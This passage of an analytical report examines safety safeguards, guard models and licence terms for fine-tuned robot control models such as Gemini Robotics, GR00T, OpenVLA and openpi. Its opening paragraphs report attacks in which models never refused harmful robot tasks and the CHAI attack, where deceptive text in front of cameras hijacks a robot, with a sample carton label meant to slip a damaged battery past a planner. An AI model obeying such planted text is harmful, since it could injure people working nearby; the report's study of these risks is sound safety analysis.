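ER 2 was not part of that experiment, and its training focuses on robots. The tested models also controlled the arms themselves, without a separate model checking their plans. But the two general-purpose models are among the most capable available, so general ability evidently does not lead to refusals. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar result by Sun and Zhang. Their attacks on GPT-6 models in the Codex agent succeeded 72% to 94% of the time, and the models never refused. When Astra controlled a real arm, it carried out all five harmful tasks, though they tried each only once.

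The dangerous instruction could also come from text in the robot's surroundings rather than from the operator. The same survey covers CHAI, an attack in which researchers hijacked robots by placing deceptive text in front of their cameras. The packing firm receives cartons covered in printed text from its suppliers every day. A label reading "damaged goods cleared for packing" might be enough to get the split battery past the planner without anyone typing anything suspicious.

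### Correcting a movement as the model generates it

A hosted ER model works between movements or interrupts them late, so something on the robot has to change the path to prevent a collision within a movement. Parada presented Gemini Robotics 2.5 as an improvement in safety, dexterity and reliability. Further training can make a VLA safer by changing its weights, while inference-time guidance can do so by adjusting each movement as the model generates it. An integrator's fine-tuning would affect the safety gains from these two methods differently.

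Guidance is easiest to explain for VLAs that use flow matching. These start with a chunk of random motor commands and refine it over several small steps until it becomes a usable movement. In a simple form of guidance, each step adds a push away from danger:

$$A_{\tau+\delta}=A_\tau+\delta\left[v_\theta(A_\tau,\tau,o)-\lambda\nabla C(A_\tau)\right]$$

Here $A_\tau$ is the unfinished chunk at stage $\tau$, $\delta$ is the step size, and $v_\theta$ is the change the trained network outputs given the camera images and instruction $o$. The cost $C$ rises as the planned path gets closer to an obstacle, $\nabla C$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the guidance pushes the other way.

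An alternative to guidance is to let the VLA finish its plan and then correct it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compares guidance with AEGIS, a method of this type. On one task, placing a bowl with an obstacle in the way, the robot succeeded in every trial with guidance and in 80% of trials with AEGIS. Guidance spreads small corrections over the whole approach, whereas a late correction has to be sharp. The gap was largest on long tasks, where the robot passes the same obstacles repeatedly and each sharp correction leaves it in a position less like those in its training data.

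These percentages count completed tasks, so they show that a robot can still be useful under guidance, but they do not measure how often it would hit a person. They also come from this method alone, and Google's model could perform better or worse.

Fine-tuning changes $v_\theta$ but not $C$ or $\lambda$, so guidance should survive it even if a learned habit of keeping clear of obstacles might not. This makes guidance one of the more promising safeguards for a model that other firms will retrain. But calculating $C$ requires knowing where the obstacles and the robot's own parts are. The packing firm has different grippers and a lower camera, so it would have to recalibrate both. A $\lambda$ that suited the original network might also be too weak once the network has been trained on 150 recordings to head straight for the carton.

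A direct test would run the same guided VLA before and after fine-tuning and count the collisions. *LIBERO-Safety* has suitable simulated scenes, including tasks alongside a human figure and tasks where the arm must avoid realistic hands holding objects. The comparison between guidance and AEGIS tests two ways of correcting a robot, not the effect of fine-tuning. Until someone publishes a before-and-after test for Gemini Robotics 2.5, an integrator has no good basis for assuming that its safety gains carry over to a retrained copy.

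### When the connection is missing

Because ER 2 needs a network, a firm that chose On-Device 2 for a site with a poor connection has to decide what the robot does during an outage.

It could make the controller halt the arms as soon as contact with ER 2 is lost. This keeps the check in place but makes the robot depend on the network. Alternatively, it could let the VLA continue with the last instruction, but then nothing would check for split batteries. A packing line might reasonably finish the current item and then wait, which works for outages of a few seconds. On a ship or in a basement with no connection at all, the robot would never start.

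The natural reply is to put a smaller guard model on the robot. This seems technically feasible, since On-Device 2 draws on Gemma, Google's family of small open models. Wizwand's *Safe Planning for Embodied Agents on EMBGUARD (test)*, a leaderboard from May 2026, compares the performance of two small guards (about 2 and 4 billion parameters) with that of much larger models.

| Model | Safe precision | Safe recall | Hazard accuracy |
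|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 42.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.4% | 71.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.4% | 66.0% | 28.7% |
| EMBGUARD-4B | 92.1% | 61.5% | 23.4% |
| EMBGUARD-2B | 90.2% | 40.0% | 6.6% |

On the usual definitions, safe precision is the share of cases labelled safe that were safe, and safe recall is the share of safe cases that the model recognised. By these measures, the 4-billion-parameter guard does about as well as models many times its size, which supports the reply. The guard may have had an advantage, since the test carries its name and its training examples were probably similar to the test cases. The large hosted models in the comparison are also about a year old.

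None of these models would be pleasant to work with. The 4-billion-parameter guard failed to recognise 38.5% of safe cases. If it had a similar error rate on the packing line and blocked everything it did not recognise as safe, it would hold up more than a third of harmless steps, and somebody would soon switch it off. About 8% of the cases it passed as safe were unsafe. The firm could reduce the false alarms by fine-tuning the guard on its own packings, but the original problem would return, because the integrator would again have retrained a safety model on examples containing no danger.

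Another option is a monitor that reads the VLA's internal state. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes one called SAFE, which predicts when an unfamiliar situation is about to make the robot fail. Such a monitor can react during a movement and needs no network. However, it predicts only failure at the task, so it could miss a hazard such as a damaged battery that the robot packs successfully. Fine-tuning also changes the VLA's internal state, so the firm would presumably have to recalibrate the monitor after every round of training.

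General safety software is becoming available as well. *LEASH* (2026) proposes a layer with three gates that can be added to nearly any system in which a foundation model directs a robot. The planner and all the gates use the same safety policy. This keeps them consistent, but if the policy omits damaged batteries, no gate will have a rule against packing them.

Fine-tuning the VLA would leave a local guard intact, because the guard is a separate model, but the provider would still lose control of it. Google could supply the guard and recommend a threshold, and the firm could change that threshold at any time without Google knowing.

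### Terms that bar safety-critical use

Google's ER 2 model card requires users to exercise discretion before using its robotics models in production, commercial or public settings. It also prohibits safety-critical uses, such as in healthcare, transport and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause "death, personal injury, or property damage".

Read literally, the last example covers most industrial robots. An arm that packs machined parts beside a person could injure that person, or damage a part by dropping it. Yet Google advertises robots that work alongside people. EconoTimes reports that in Google's trial with Mercedes-Benz, an ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled a humanoid's hands and arms. Google probably does not intend to forbid all of this, though large partners may have separate agreements.

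The prohibition makes better sense on a narrower reading, in which a use is safety-critical if people get hurt when the model fails. If a fence or a certified stop function protects the packing firm's staff whatever ER 2 does, a mistake by ER 2 ruins a carton and wastes some time. If the firm removes the fence because ER 2 stops the arms when somebody approaches, somebody could lose a hand through the same mistake. On this reading, the firm may use ER 2 to plan the packing and to order additional stops, but it may not rely on ER 2 to keep people safe. The wording does not settle which reading is right, and a cautious firm would ask Google before installing the robot.

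ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a third-party summary, reports that developers are solely responsible for what the service does when they use it. It also reports that Google may use material sent to the unpaid service to improve its products, but makes an exception for the paid service. A firm streaming video of its staff and its customers' parts would therefore want the paid service.

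The summary lists bans on developing competing models and replicating parts of the service. These could affect the firm that most needs an offline guard, because the cheapest way to make one would be to collect ER 2's judgments on thousands of packing scenes and train a small model to copy them. Google might well treat that as replication.

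## NVIDIA's GR00T: downloadable weights under a vendor licence

The packing firm could avoid Google's waitlist by choosing Isaac GR00T N1.7, a VLA with three billion parameters whose weights NVIDIA posts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The firm could then do all the fine-tuning itself, without uploading anything to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's developer walkthrough gives a command that reads the base model and a folder of demonstrations and saves the new checkpoints to another folder on the user's machine. NVIDIA would control the firm's use of the model mainly through the licence.

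### From research-only to commercial use

NVIDIA introduced the first version, GR00T N1, in March 2025. It released the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but put the weights under separate terms, which the model card, *GR00T N1 2B*, calls the "Nvidia License". That year, park10 asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, whether a company could fine-tune the weights for industrial robots and use them commercially. The reply was that the licence covered only research because of restrictions on the pre-training data ("it's a data issue, not a license choice"), and that there was no way to request an exception.

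The restriction kept GR00T out of production, but it protected the owners of training data rather than people working near robots. NVIDIA could therefore lift it without showing that the model was safe for factory use.

NVIDIA (2026) announced GR00T N1.7 on 17 April 2026, describing it as commercially licensed and ready for production in material handling, packaging and inspection. In a forum post titled *EARLY ACCESS*, NVIDIA told developers who had been testing GR00T in research that the licensing barrier to deployment was gone. New training data probably made the licence change possible, since N1.7 was trained partly on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands.

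The April release was an "early access" (EA) version with limited support. By 28 July, NVIDIA's repository listed N1.7 as generally available, according to CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained* (2026). A July copy of the model card still has "EA" in the version name.

NVIDIA had also previewed a successor called GR00T N2, planned for the end of 2026. On 9 November it presented GR00T 2, presumably the same model under a shorter name. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported on 18 November that the weights would follow in December and that NVIDIA had not announced a licence. Some companies already have the model, including Foxconn, which is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens, which is evaluating it (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). Until the public release, NVIDIA knows who its users are, much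 as Google does with its trusted testers.

The new licence will matter more because GR00T 2 is much easier to adapt. It averaged 71% success across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five. Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of data, according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, although a new type of robot still needs some general movement data first. At that rate, the packing firm could adapt the model to a new product in a morning, but safety testing would take far longer than the training.

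### What the licence requires of someone who fine-tunes

NVIDIA's model card lists N1.7 under the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement, last modified on 24 October 2025. The agreement allows the packing firm to use, change and sell the model worldwide without paying a royalty. The retrained checkpoint is a "Derivative Model", which the firm owns, subject to NVIDIA's rights in the original.

The licence does not require the firm to tell NVIDIA that it has fine-tuned the model, to test the result or to report accidents. The model card does call for additional testing of fine-tuned models with data from the intended use.

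The firm must still credit NVIDIA, even if the checkpoint never leaves the factory. Anyone who uses an "NVIDIA Cosmos Model" to create a derivative must put the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a related website, in the product's documentation or somewhere similar, so a line in the robot's manual would be enough. Cosmos is NVIDIA's family of models for understanding and simulating the physical world, and N1.7 contains one of them. The agreement's definition extends to any multimodal model shared under it, so it seems to include GR00T itself.

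Use must also be consistent with NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms. The agreement links to these terms instead of reproducing them, so a firm that files a copy of the agreement also needs a dated copy of the linked page and someone to check the page for changes.

If the firm sells the packing cell with the checkpoint inside, it is distributing the model, so the redistribution rules apply. It must give recipients of the original model a copy of the agreement and a text file with NVIDIA's attribution notice. It may set "additional or different" terms for its own modifications, provided its use and distribution of the original still comply with the agreement. This is a weak flow-down clause (a term that obliges a licensee to pass restrictions on), because the agreement does not expressly require the firm to write the guardrail condition into its customer's contract. Under the agreement, anyone who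 uses any portion of the model or a derivative agrees to be bound, but a customer who has never seen the document may dispute that.

The packing firm also takes on most of the financial risk. NVIDIA supplies the model without a warranty, limits its own liability as far as the law allows, and requires users to cover third-party claims arising from their use of the model or a derivative. If the arms injured a visiting technician who then sued NVIDIA, NVIDIA could ask the firm to pay. If someone at the firm has read these terms, they give it a reason to test its robot thoroughly.

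The grounds for losing the licence include suing anybody on the claim that the model infringes a copyright or patent, and tampering with a guardrail. NVIDIA may also update the agreement to comply with legal or regulatory requirements, after which users must accept the new version or stop using the model. This power could become important for safety. If a law required providers to ensure that somebody tests retrained robot models, NVIDIA could add a testing duty to a licence that firms had accepted years earlier.

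### Can ordinary fine-tuning remove a guardrail?

The October 2025 text still contains the guardrail clause, which automatically ends a user's rights if the user bypasses, disables, circumvents or reduces the efficacy of a guardrail in the model "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The definition covers technical limitations, safety guardrails and their settings, encryption, security, digital rights management and authentication.

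This is easy to apply to a chatbot with a separate filter for harmful requests, where deleting the filter ends the licence unless the user replaces it with a comparable one. It is harder to apply to N1.7, whose model card describes a network that turns images, an instruction and joint readings into motor commands, with no separate component that checks them. The card makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms" before deployment, which suggests that NVIDIA does not think the model has adequate guardrails of its own.

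On a narrow reading, the clause has almost nothing to apply to, because N1.7 has no filter for the packing firm to disable. The clause lists "safety guardrail" alongside encryption and authentication, which are distinct, built-in mechanisms that can be switched off, so the term most naturally means a mechanism of that kind.

A broader reading of "guardrail" would include caution that the model has learned. Suppose a later GR00T pauses whenever a hand enters the carton. That behaviour would exist only in the weights, but the agreement defines the model to include "learnt weights", so the guardrail would be contained in the model. If the packing firm then trains on 150 recordings without any hands in them and the pause disappears, it has arguably reduced the efficacy of a guardrail. The wording does not require intent or even awareness.

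I doubt NVIDIA means the clause to reach that far. In the agreement, NVIDIA expressly invites users to create derivatives, and it publishes the command for doing so. On the broad reading, a firm could lose its licence by following the official instructions with harmless data.

A more plausible distinction is between removing a guardrail deliberately and losing it by accident. If the pauses slowed the packing line and the firm recorded demonstrations specifically to train them away, it would be hard to argue that the firm had left the guardrail alone. But this distinction concerns the firm's conduct, and the robot would be equally dangerous in both cases. Accidental loss is also more likely, since few integrators set out to make a robot less careful.

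Proving a breach would also be difficult. To show that fine-tuning made a guardrail less effective, NVIDIA would need to know how effective it was before. Jang and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of N1.7 moved the arm when given an empty instruction, but they did not show that the original would have kept still. NVIDIA could solve this by naming a safety behaviour in the model card and publishing a test and a baseline. If the baseline was, say, that the arms stopped in 190 of 200 trials with a hand in the workspace, the packing firm could repeat the trials after fine-tuning. If the arms then stopped in only 120, the firm would know that it needed a replacement guardrail.

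It is also unclear what would count as "substantially similar". A light curtain, which halts the arms when something breaks a beam, might be a better safeguard than training the model to pause when it detects hands. But it would not replace a learned refusal to pack a damaged battery, because the curtain does not detect whether the part in the gripper is damaged. A planner that checks each item would be a closer substitute.

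NVIDIA's usual fine-tuning command freezes the language model and trains the vision component and the parts that generate movements. If N1.7 inherited any tendency to refuse dangerous instructions, that tendency is most likely in the language model. The firm doing the fine-tuning could show that it had not altered those weights, but the newly trained action component might not respond to any signal from them.

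The licence terminates automatically, so NVIDIA does not have to discover the breach or send a notice. A firm could lose its rights during a training run without either side knowing, and the robot would keep working. Whether anyone enforces such clauses is a separate question.

### A newer agreement without the clause

In April 2026 NVIDIA issued a second document with a confusingly similar name, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. It omits the first document's guardrail clause and its reference to the Trustworthy AI terms (NVIDIA, 2026).

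| | Open Model License Agreement (October 2025) | Open Model Agreement (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Revocable on stated grounds | Irrevocable, apart from the litigation clause |
| Removing a guardrail | Ends the user's rights unless replaced | Not mentioned |
| Trustworthy AI terms | Apply | Not mentioned |
| Suing over infringement by the model | Ends the licence | Ends the licence |
| Later changes by NVIDIA | Allowed for legal and regulatory reasons | No such provision |
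| Covering third-party claims | User's duty | User's duty |

NVIDIA has used the newer agreement for at least one fine-tuned copy of N1.7, a version released on 1 July 2026 and trained on 402 demonstrations of a Unitree G1 humanoid picking up an apple and putting it down elsewhere (NVIDIA, 2026). The base model's card and the Hugging Face page for another NVIDIA variant, GR00T-H-N1.7, both list the older agreement. As the owner, NVIDIA can license its own derivatives as it likes, but models in the same family therefore come with different duties.

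Only the older agreement makes the licence depend on preserving a safeguard, which suggests that NVIDIA did not consider the guardrail clause essential for a robot model. Both agreements require the user to cover third-party claims against NVIDIA. If NVIDIA releases GR00T 2 under the newer agreement, it will have no contractual grounds to object when an integrator trains safety behaviour out of the model.

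### Apache 2.0 or NVIDIA's licence?

NVIDIA's own documents conflict on which licence, and therefore which duties, apply to N1.7. The developer walkthrough says the model is released under the "permissive Apache 2.0 license", but the model card names the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement. In the Hugging Face thread *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, hrayo712 pointed out the same conflict between the card and NVIDIA's GitHub page and asked for clarification. The thread shows no reply.

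The most likely explanation is that Apache 2.0 covers the code and NVIDIA's own licence covers the weights, as with the first GR00T. For a related project on whole-body humanoid control, NVIDIA's *License* page explicitly puts the source code under Apache 2.0 and the trained checkpoints under the NVIDIA Open Model License. The N1.7 card is also the more specific document, since it accompanies the weights.

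Which licence applies matters to the packing firm because Apache 2.0 has no guardrail condition or code of ethics and does not require the firm to cover claims against NVIDIA. An engineer who read only the walkthrough could reasonably conclude that the firm only had to preserve a few notices when passing the model on, whereas the licence given in the model card can end automatically.

The safest course is to follow the stricter licence and keep a dated copy of the card. But the guardrail clause, which is meant to preserve safety behaviour, has little effect if the engineers who choose the training data do not know about it. They are more likely to read the walkthrough than the agreement.

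### The gated component

N1.7 uses another NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, to interpret images and instructions. This model is gated, so users must log in to Hugging Face, share their contact information and accept a licence before downloading the files, according to NVIDIA's page, *Cosmos Reason2 2B*.

NVIDIA does not ask on the page what the user plans to build. It appears to grant access once users accept the conditions, and with 876,652 downloads in one month it could hardly review each request by hand. The packing firm would give its name but would not apply for approval of its robot.

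The acceptance box at the gate shows a shortened licence text dated September 2025. Its guardrail clause covers users who "bypass or disable" a guardrail but omits those who reduce its efficacy, the case most relevant to fine-tuning. The full wording appears in a note further down the same page, so a user who read only the box would think the licence forbids less than it does.

NVIDIA warns on this page that errors by the model carry "inherent life-safety risks", including collisions and unintended contact with people, because its outputs directly influence what a robot does. NVIDIA makes users responsible for safe integration. Google takes the extra precaution of approving testers individually before giving them a model with similar risks.

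The gate does not give NVIDIA a reliable way to switch robots off. Some software for N1.7 fetches Cosmos-Reason2-2B from Hugging Face when it loads the model, so a computer without access to the gated files cannot start the model. NVIDIA could in principle withdraw a firm's access, but the firm can keep a local copy, as it would have to for a robot that works offline. The N1.7 checkpoint also already contains the component's weights, so the download is probably a quirk of the software that a competent engineer could work around. Even if NVIDIA could switch the arms off this way, the gate would not let it monitor how they behave.

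The contact details are more useful. If NVIDIA discovered that Cosmos-Reason2-2B often failed to notice people in dim light, it could write to everyone who had accepted the terms. It could also write to them about a change in the licence. But the person who accepted the terms may have since left the firm, and the messages would not reach anyone who got a retrained model from somebody else.

### How one derivative passes the terms on

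The Hugging Face user andrewc76 fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 to make a Unitree G1 robot pick up an apple, walk left and put it on a plate, and posted the checkpoint as *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*. At the time, NVIDIA had published no version of N1.7 for this robot, and the base model succeeded at the task about 0% of the time. The developer froze Cosmos-Reason2-2B and trained only the parts that generate movements. The fine-tuned model succeeded in seven of ten simulated attempts.

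The page identifies the checkpoint as a derivative of N1.7 and includes the agreement, the notice file and the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". Anyone who wants the files must share contact details and accept NVIDIA's terms again. The developer added this second gate to match the one on Cosmos-Reason2-2B, although the agreement does not expressly require it.

The developer accepted the checkpoint's terms and reproduced them in full, so this is about as well as the licence can work. But the only behaviour the page reports is how often the robot completes the task. Its one prominent warning is about a settings mismatch that crashes the program on the first step. The page includes no test with a person nearby and no comparison of how the base and retrained models react to a dangerous instruction, because the licence requires neither.

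If the packing firm fine-tuned this checkpoint, its model would be two rounds of fine-tuning away from the one NVIDIA released. The firm would know whom to credit and which agreement to read, but not whether the first round had removed any cautious behaviour the original had. NVIDIA could not tell it, having seen neither round, and might not even know that the firm had the model, because the second gate collects contact details for andrewc76.

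## OpenVLA and openpi: permissive licences over restricted base models

NVIDIA wrote the terms for both GR00T and the Cosmos model inside it. Many other robot models contain a network from a different company, whose terms can still apply to the packing firm's checkpoint. Two widely used examples are OpenVLA, a VLA from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Google DeepMind and the Toyota Research Institute, and openpi, Physical Intelligence's public collection of models, including π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA has an MIT licence and openpi has an Apache 2.0 licence, both of which are permissive. But OpenVLA started from Meta's Llama 2 and the openpi models from Google's PaliGemma, and Meta and Google both prohibit some uses of those models.

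### Which licence covers OpenVLA?

Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) built OpenVLA by combining Llama 2 with networks that process images and training the result on 970,000 demonstrations from real robots. Most of OpenVLA's seven billion parameters came from Llama 2.

The Hugging Face model card for OpenVLA lists every checkpoint under the MIT licence. On GitHub, the OpenVLA team licenses the code under MIT but warns that both released models are "subject to the Llama Community License". Someone who re-uploaded the weights to Hugging Face also copied the MIT statement.

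The GitHub warning is almost certainly right, because the team can grant rights in its own work but not in Meta's Llama 2. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, anyone who uses "any portion or element" of the Llama Materials accepts the terms, even without clicking a button. The packing firm could therefore accept Meta's terms by running OpenVLA, without seeing them.

The firm might argue that the weights are no longer Meta's, but the argument is weak. It has some support in the agreement, which makes whoever creates a derivative its owner, and both the OpenVLA team and the firm have changed the weights. The rules on redistribution also mention "derivative works", while the rule on use mentions only the Llama Materials. However, the firm's right to make a derivative comes from the agreement, and a derivative still contains much of the original. This is especially clear with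 low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

### Heavy machinery and other forbidden uses

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including military uses, weapons and the operation of "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Meta kept the machinery ban in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

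The choice of base model can decide whether a machine is allowed. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an autonomous wheel loader that a company called Actor runs at a commercial site in Utah. It scoops material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. A wheel loader is clearly heavy machinery, so Actor would have broken Meta's policy if it had fine-tuned OpenVLA for the job. Google's policy for Gemma has no machinery clause, so it would not rule out running the same loader on a fine-tuned π0.5 on those grounds.

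The packing firm's two arms are probably not heavy machinery, but they could injure someone, and the policy's general wording covers any activity with that risk. Read literally, it would rule out most robots that work near people. Meta probably didn't intend this, since the policy was written for a language model and most of its other items concern chatbot requests for help with things like fraud, malware and illegal drugs.

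The policy's most useful term for robot safety, the last item on its list of prohibited uses, requires users to disclose "any known dangers of your AI system" to end users. If the packing firm found that its arms did not stop for a hand in the carton, it would have to tell whoever bought the packing cell. But the duty covers only known dangers, so a firm that never tested for this would have nothing to disclose.

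### Google's terms for the openpi models

Ecosyste.ms lists openpi under Apache 2.0, but Physical Intelligence must also include a copy of Google's Gemma terms because, as Intel's *General-purpose robot foundation model (Pi0)* explains, the larger of π0's two networks started from PaliGemma's weights. Presumably Apache 2.0 covers Physical Intelligence's own contribution and the Gemma terms cover what came from Google. Hugging Face's robotics library, LeRobot, hosts its own version of π0.5, and an earlier copy of the card for LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* gives the licence only as "gemma".

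Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are clearer than Meta's agreement about whether they cover fine-tuned models. They apply to "Model Derivatives", which include modifications, works based on Gemma and separate models trained to imitate it. π0.5 is a modification of Gemma, so the terms also cover a π0.5 checkpoint fine-tuned on 150 packings.

| | Llama 2 agreement | Gemma terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use restrictions name derivatives | No | Yes |
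| What a seller must pass on | A copy of the agreement | A copy, plus the use restrictions as an enforceable contract term |
| Heavy machinery | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| What the user must delete after termination | Llama Materials | Gemma and all derivatives |
| Covering third-party claims | User's duty | No such duty |

The second row matters if the firm sells its packing cell. Google's full flow-down clause is stronger than NVIDIA's version because it requires the seller to write the restrictions into its contract with the customer.

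Some developers pass the terms on. *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, a conversion of π0 to another file format, includes both licences, Google's required notice and a statement of what had changed. Others use a label that hides these terms. *OpenPIE-0.6* is an outside developer's rebuild of π0.6, a later Physical Intelligence model. It contains a PaliGemma network, but its page advertises an Apache 2.0 licence. An integrator who relied on that label would not know that Google's restrictions applied.

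In *The license is just `gemma` but the model card contains a restriction*, maxhbr points out that PaliGemma's own page lists the Gemma terms as the licence but also describes the model as "for research purposes only". If that phrase were binding, nobody could use π0.5 in a factory. It probably isn't, because the Gemma terms allow general use, subject to their restrictions, and state that they are the whole agreement between the parties. A cautious firm would still ask Google to confirm this.

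The restrictions have little to do with robots. Most concern generated content such as spam, hate speech and sexual material, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy 2024-02-21*. A ban on "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities" could apply to physical action, but its examples are things like crime, fraud and unlicensed medical practice. A ban on tracking people without their consent could apply to a mobile robot that follows staff around a warehouse.

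The policy also forbids attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. The word "attempts" makes this narrower than NVIDIA's guardrail clause, which on a broad reading could cover the accidental loss of a guardrail. If the packing firm's harmless recordings weakened a learned stop, the firm would not have attempted to circumvent it. Neither Google's terms nor Meta's require an integrator to test a robot model after retraining it.

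### The newer Gemma licence

Google dropped these restrictions for the weights of its newest Gemma models in spring 2026, when it released them under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). But developers who use Gemma 4 through Google's API still have to follow a prohibited-use policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M on Google's developer forum (*GEMMA API. Important question*).

Google did not extend the new licence to older versions, which robot models tend to use. Physical Intelligence built its April 2026 model, π0.7, on Gemma 3, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A robot company would have to repeat its robot training on Gemma 4 to escape the old terms, because relabelling an existing checkpoint would not change where its weights came from.

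### A chain without use restrictions

SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter VLA from Hugging Face, comes close to being permissively licensed throughout. Its base is a vision-language model that Hugging Face's *SmolVLM2-500M-Video-Instruct* page lists under Apache 2.0. But a December 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *SmolVLA* model card had no licence field, so a careful firm could not have been sure it was allowed to use the model. In *Open source License info*, hongjianfan, a user who wanted to fine-tune SmolVLA for a conference demonstration, had to ask what its licence was. By April 2026, Mixpeek's model catalogue showed Apache 2.0 in its *smolvla_base* listing.

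Larger models are now available under similarly permissive licences. In November 2026 the video-generation company Runway released Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot actions together. Runway licensed the weights, inference code and fine-tuning code under Apache 2.0 and explicitly allows commercial use (*Praxis-1 Is Now Available*, 2026). On RoboLab-120, a robot benchmark from NVIDIA, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of episodes, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. An integrator can therefore avoid the Gemma terms without accepting a weaker model.

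Training data is the hardest layer to check. OpenVLA was trained on Open X-Embodiment, which the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index describes as more than 70 separate robot datasets with over two million recordings. Physical Intelligence also used Open X-Embodiment for π0. Each dataset can have its own terms, but the OpenVLA team's warning about inherited restrictions covers only base models. Restrictions on training data have already kept the first GR00T weights out of production.

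The packing firm's customers would lose little safety protection if it switched from π0.5 to SmolVLA or Praxis-1, just a list of forbidden uses written mainly for chatbots. They would lose slightly more if it switched from OpenVLA, because Meta's requirement that the firm disclose known dangers would also no longer apply, although product-safety law may impose a similar duty.

### Fine-tuning without telling anyone

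The instructions in Physical Intelligence's *openpi* would take the packing firm from its recordings to a moving robot without any contact with the company.

1. The firm converts its 150 packings to the LeRobot data format with a script that it adapts from an example.

2. It writes a configuration file that maps its cameras and joints to the model's inputs and outputs, then calculates the average and spread of each joint reading.

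3. It starts training. The software downloads the π0.5 base checkpoint automatically and saves the retrained versions in a local folder.

4. It starts a program on its own computer that receives camera images and returns motor commands.

A small firm can obtain the necessary hardware. Fine-tuning with LoRA requires a graphics card with more than 22.5 GB of memory, such as the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Fine-tuning all the weights requires more than 70 GB, and therefore a data-centre processor. Physical Intelligence (2025) found that between 1 and 20 hours of data was enough for a variety of tasks. If each packing takes 40 seconds, the firm's recordings total 100 minutes.

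OpenVLA's scripts support the same kind of local training. Training locally removes the first five of the six points where a provider could intervene. The sixth is the contract, and its restrictions come from Meta or Google. Neither company has tested the robot model, and the organisations that built it require little more than a copyright notice.

### What the provider can still do

A provider that has given away its weights can still influence integrators through documentation, default settings, new versions and tests. Physical Intelligence developed π0 for its own robots, so it warns in openpi that the model "may or may not work for you". This is an honest warning about performance, but the packing firm can't learn from it what the arms might do to a person.

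A more specific warning appears in the troubleshooting advice and concerns step 2. The software rescales each joint reading before the network receives it. In the simplest version,

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the reading, $\mu$ is its average in the firm's recordings and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Suppose one wrist joint hardly turns during the 150 packings, so that $\sigma$ is only 0.001 radians. If somebody later bumps the wrist by 0.05 radians, about three degrees, $z$ is 50, whereas nearly all the training values were between −3 and 3. Nobody can say in advance how the network will respond. Physical Intelligence notes that rarely used joints can produce huge values and suggests adjusting the statistics by hand. It lists the problem as a cause of failed training runs, but it could also cause a sudden movement in a robot that had trained without trouble.

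Default settings may influence more integrators than warnings do, because they also affect people who never read the documentation. In September 2025 Physical Intelligence added an improved "idle filter" for training on DROID, a public dataset of single-arm recordings. The filter presumably removes stretches in which the arm is still. Removing them makes sense for efficiency, but Jang and colleagues identified deleted pauses as one reason that VLAs keep moving when they should not. The company could instead use its example configuration to add recordings of an arm holding still.

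Providers can also help by supplying tests. Physical Intelligence includes a script that measures whether a fine-tuned model completes the simulated tasks in LIBERO, and another that feeds the model a random input to confirm that it runs. Adding the scenes with people from *LIBERO-Safety* would give integrators a safety test in a format they already use, though it would not reproduce the packing firm's workstation.

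The AI Agent Index lists no guardrails or shutdown procedures for OpenVLA and describes it as a base model. OpenVLA cannot explain or refuse in words, because its developers trained it to produce only actions.

### Why nobody can recall a released version

If Physical Intelligence discovered that π0.5 often fails to detect hands in dim light, it could take the file off its servers, publish a warning and release a corrected version. New users would get the corrected version, but the packing firm would still have the old one, because openpi keeps a copy of the downloaded checkpoint on the user's computer and does not need to download it again.

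Physical Intelligence also has no control over copies hosted by others. LeRobot recorded 21,342 downloads of its version of π0.5 in one month and listed 328 models fine-tuned from it. A Hugging Face user called Iambackup has posted another copy. Even if all these hosts deleted their files, the fine-tuned models would remain, and each contains the original defect in an altered form. Unlike a carmaker, which can write to registered owners about a faulty brake, Physical Intelligence has no list of owners to contact, and download counts do not identify them.

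The licences don't provide a way to withdraw a faulty model either. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permission irrevocably, so Physical Intelligence could not revoke it because of a defect. Google has more legal power than Physical Intelligence over the firm's π0.5 checkpoint. It can end a user's rights, require them to delete every derivative, and restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but only if the user breaks the Gemma terms, and a firm with a faulty model has not broken them. The openpi software also runs the model from a local folder, so it is unclear how a remote restriction would work.

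### The models Physical Intelligence kept

Physical Intelligence released π0's weights in February 2025 and π0.5's that September. According to LeRobot, several π0.5 components, including the one that predicts the next subtask, "were not released upstream". A copy of openpi from August 2026 still offered only these two models and a variant of π0.

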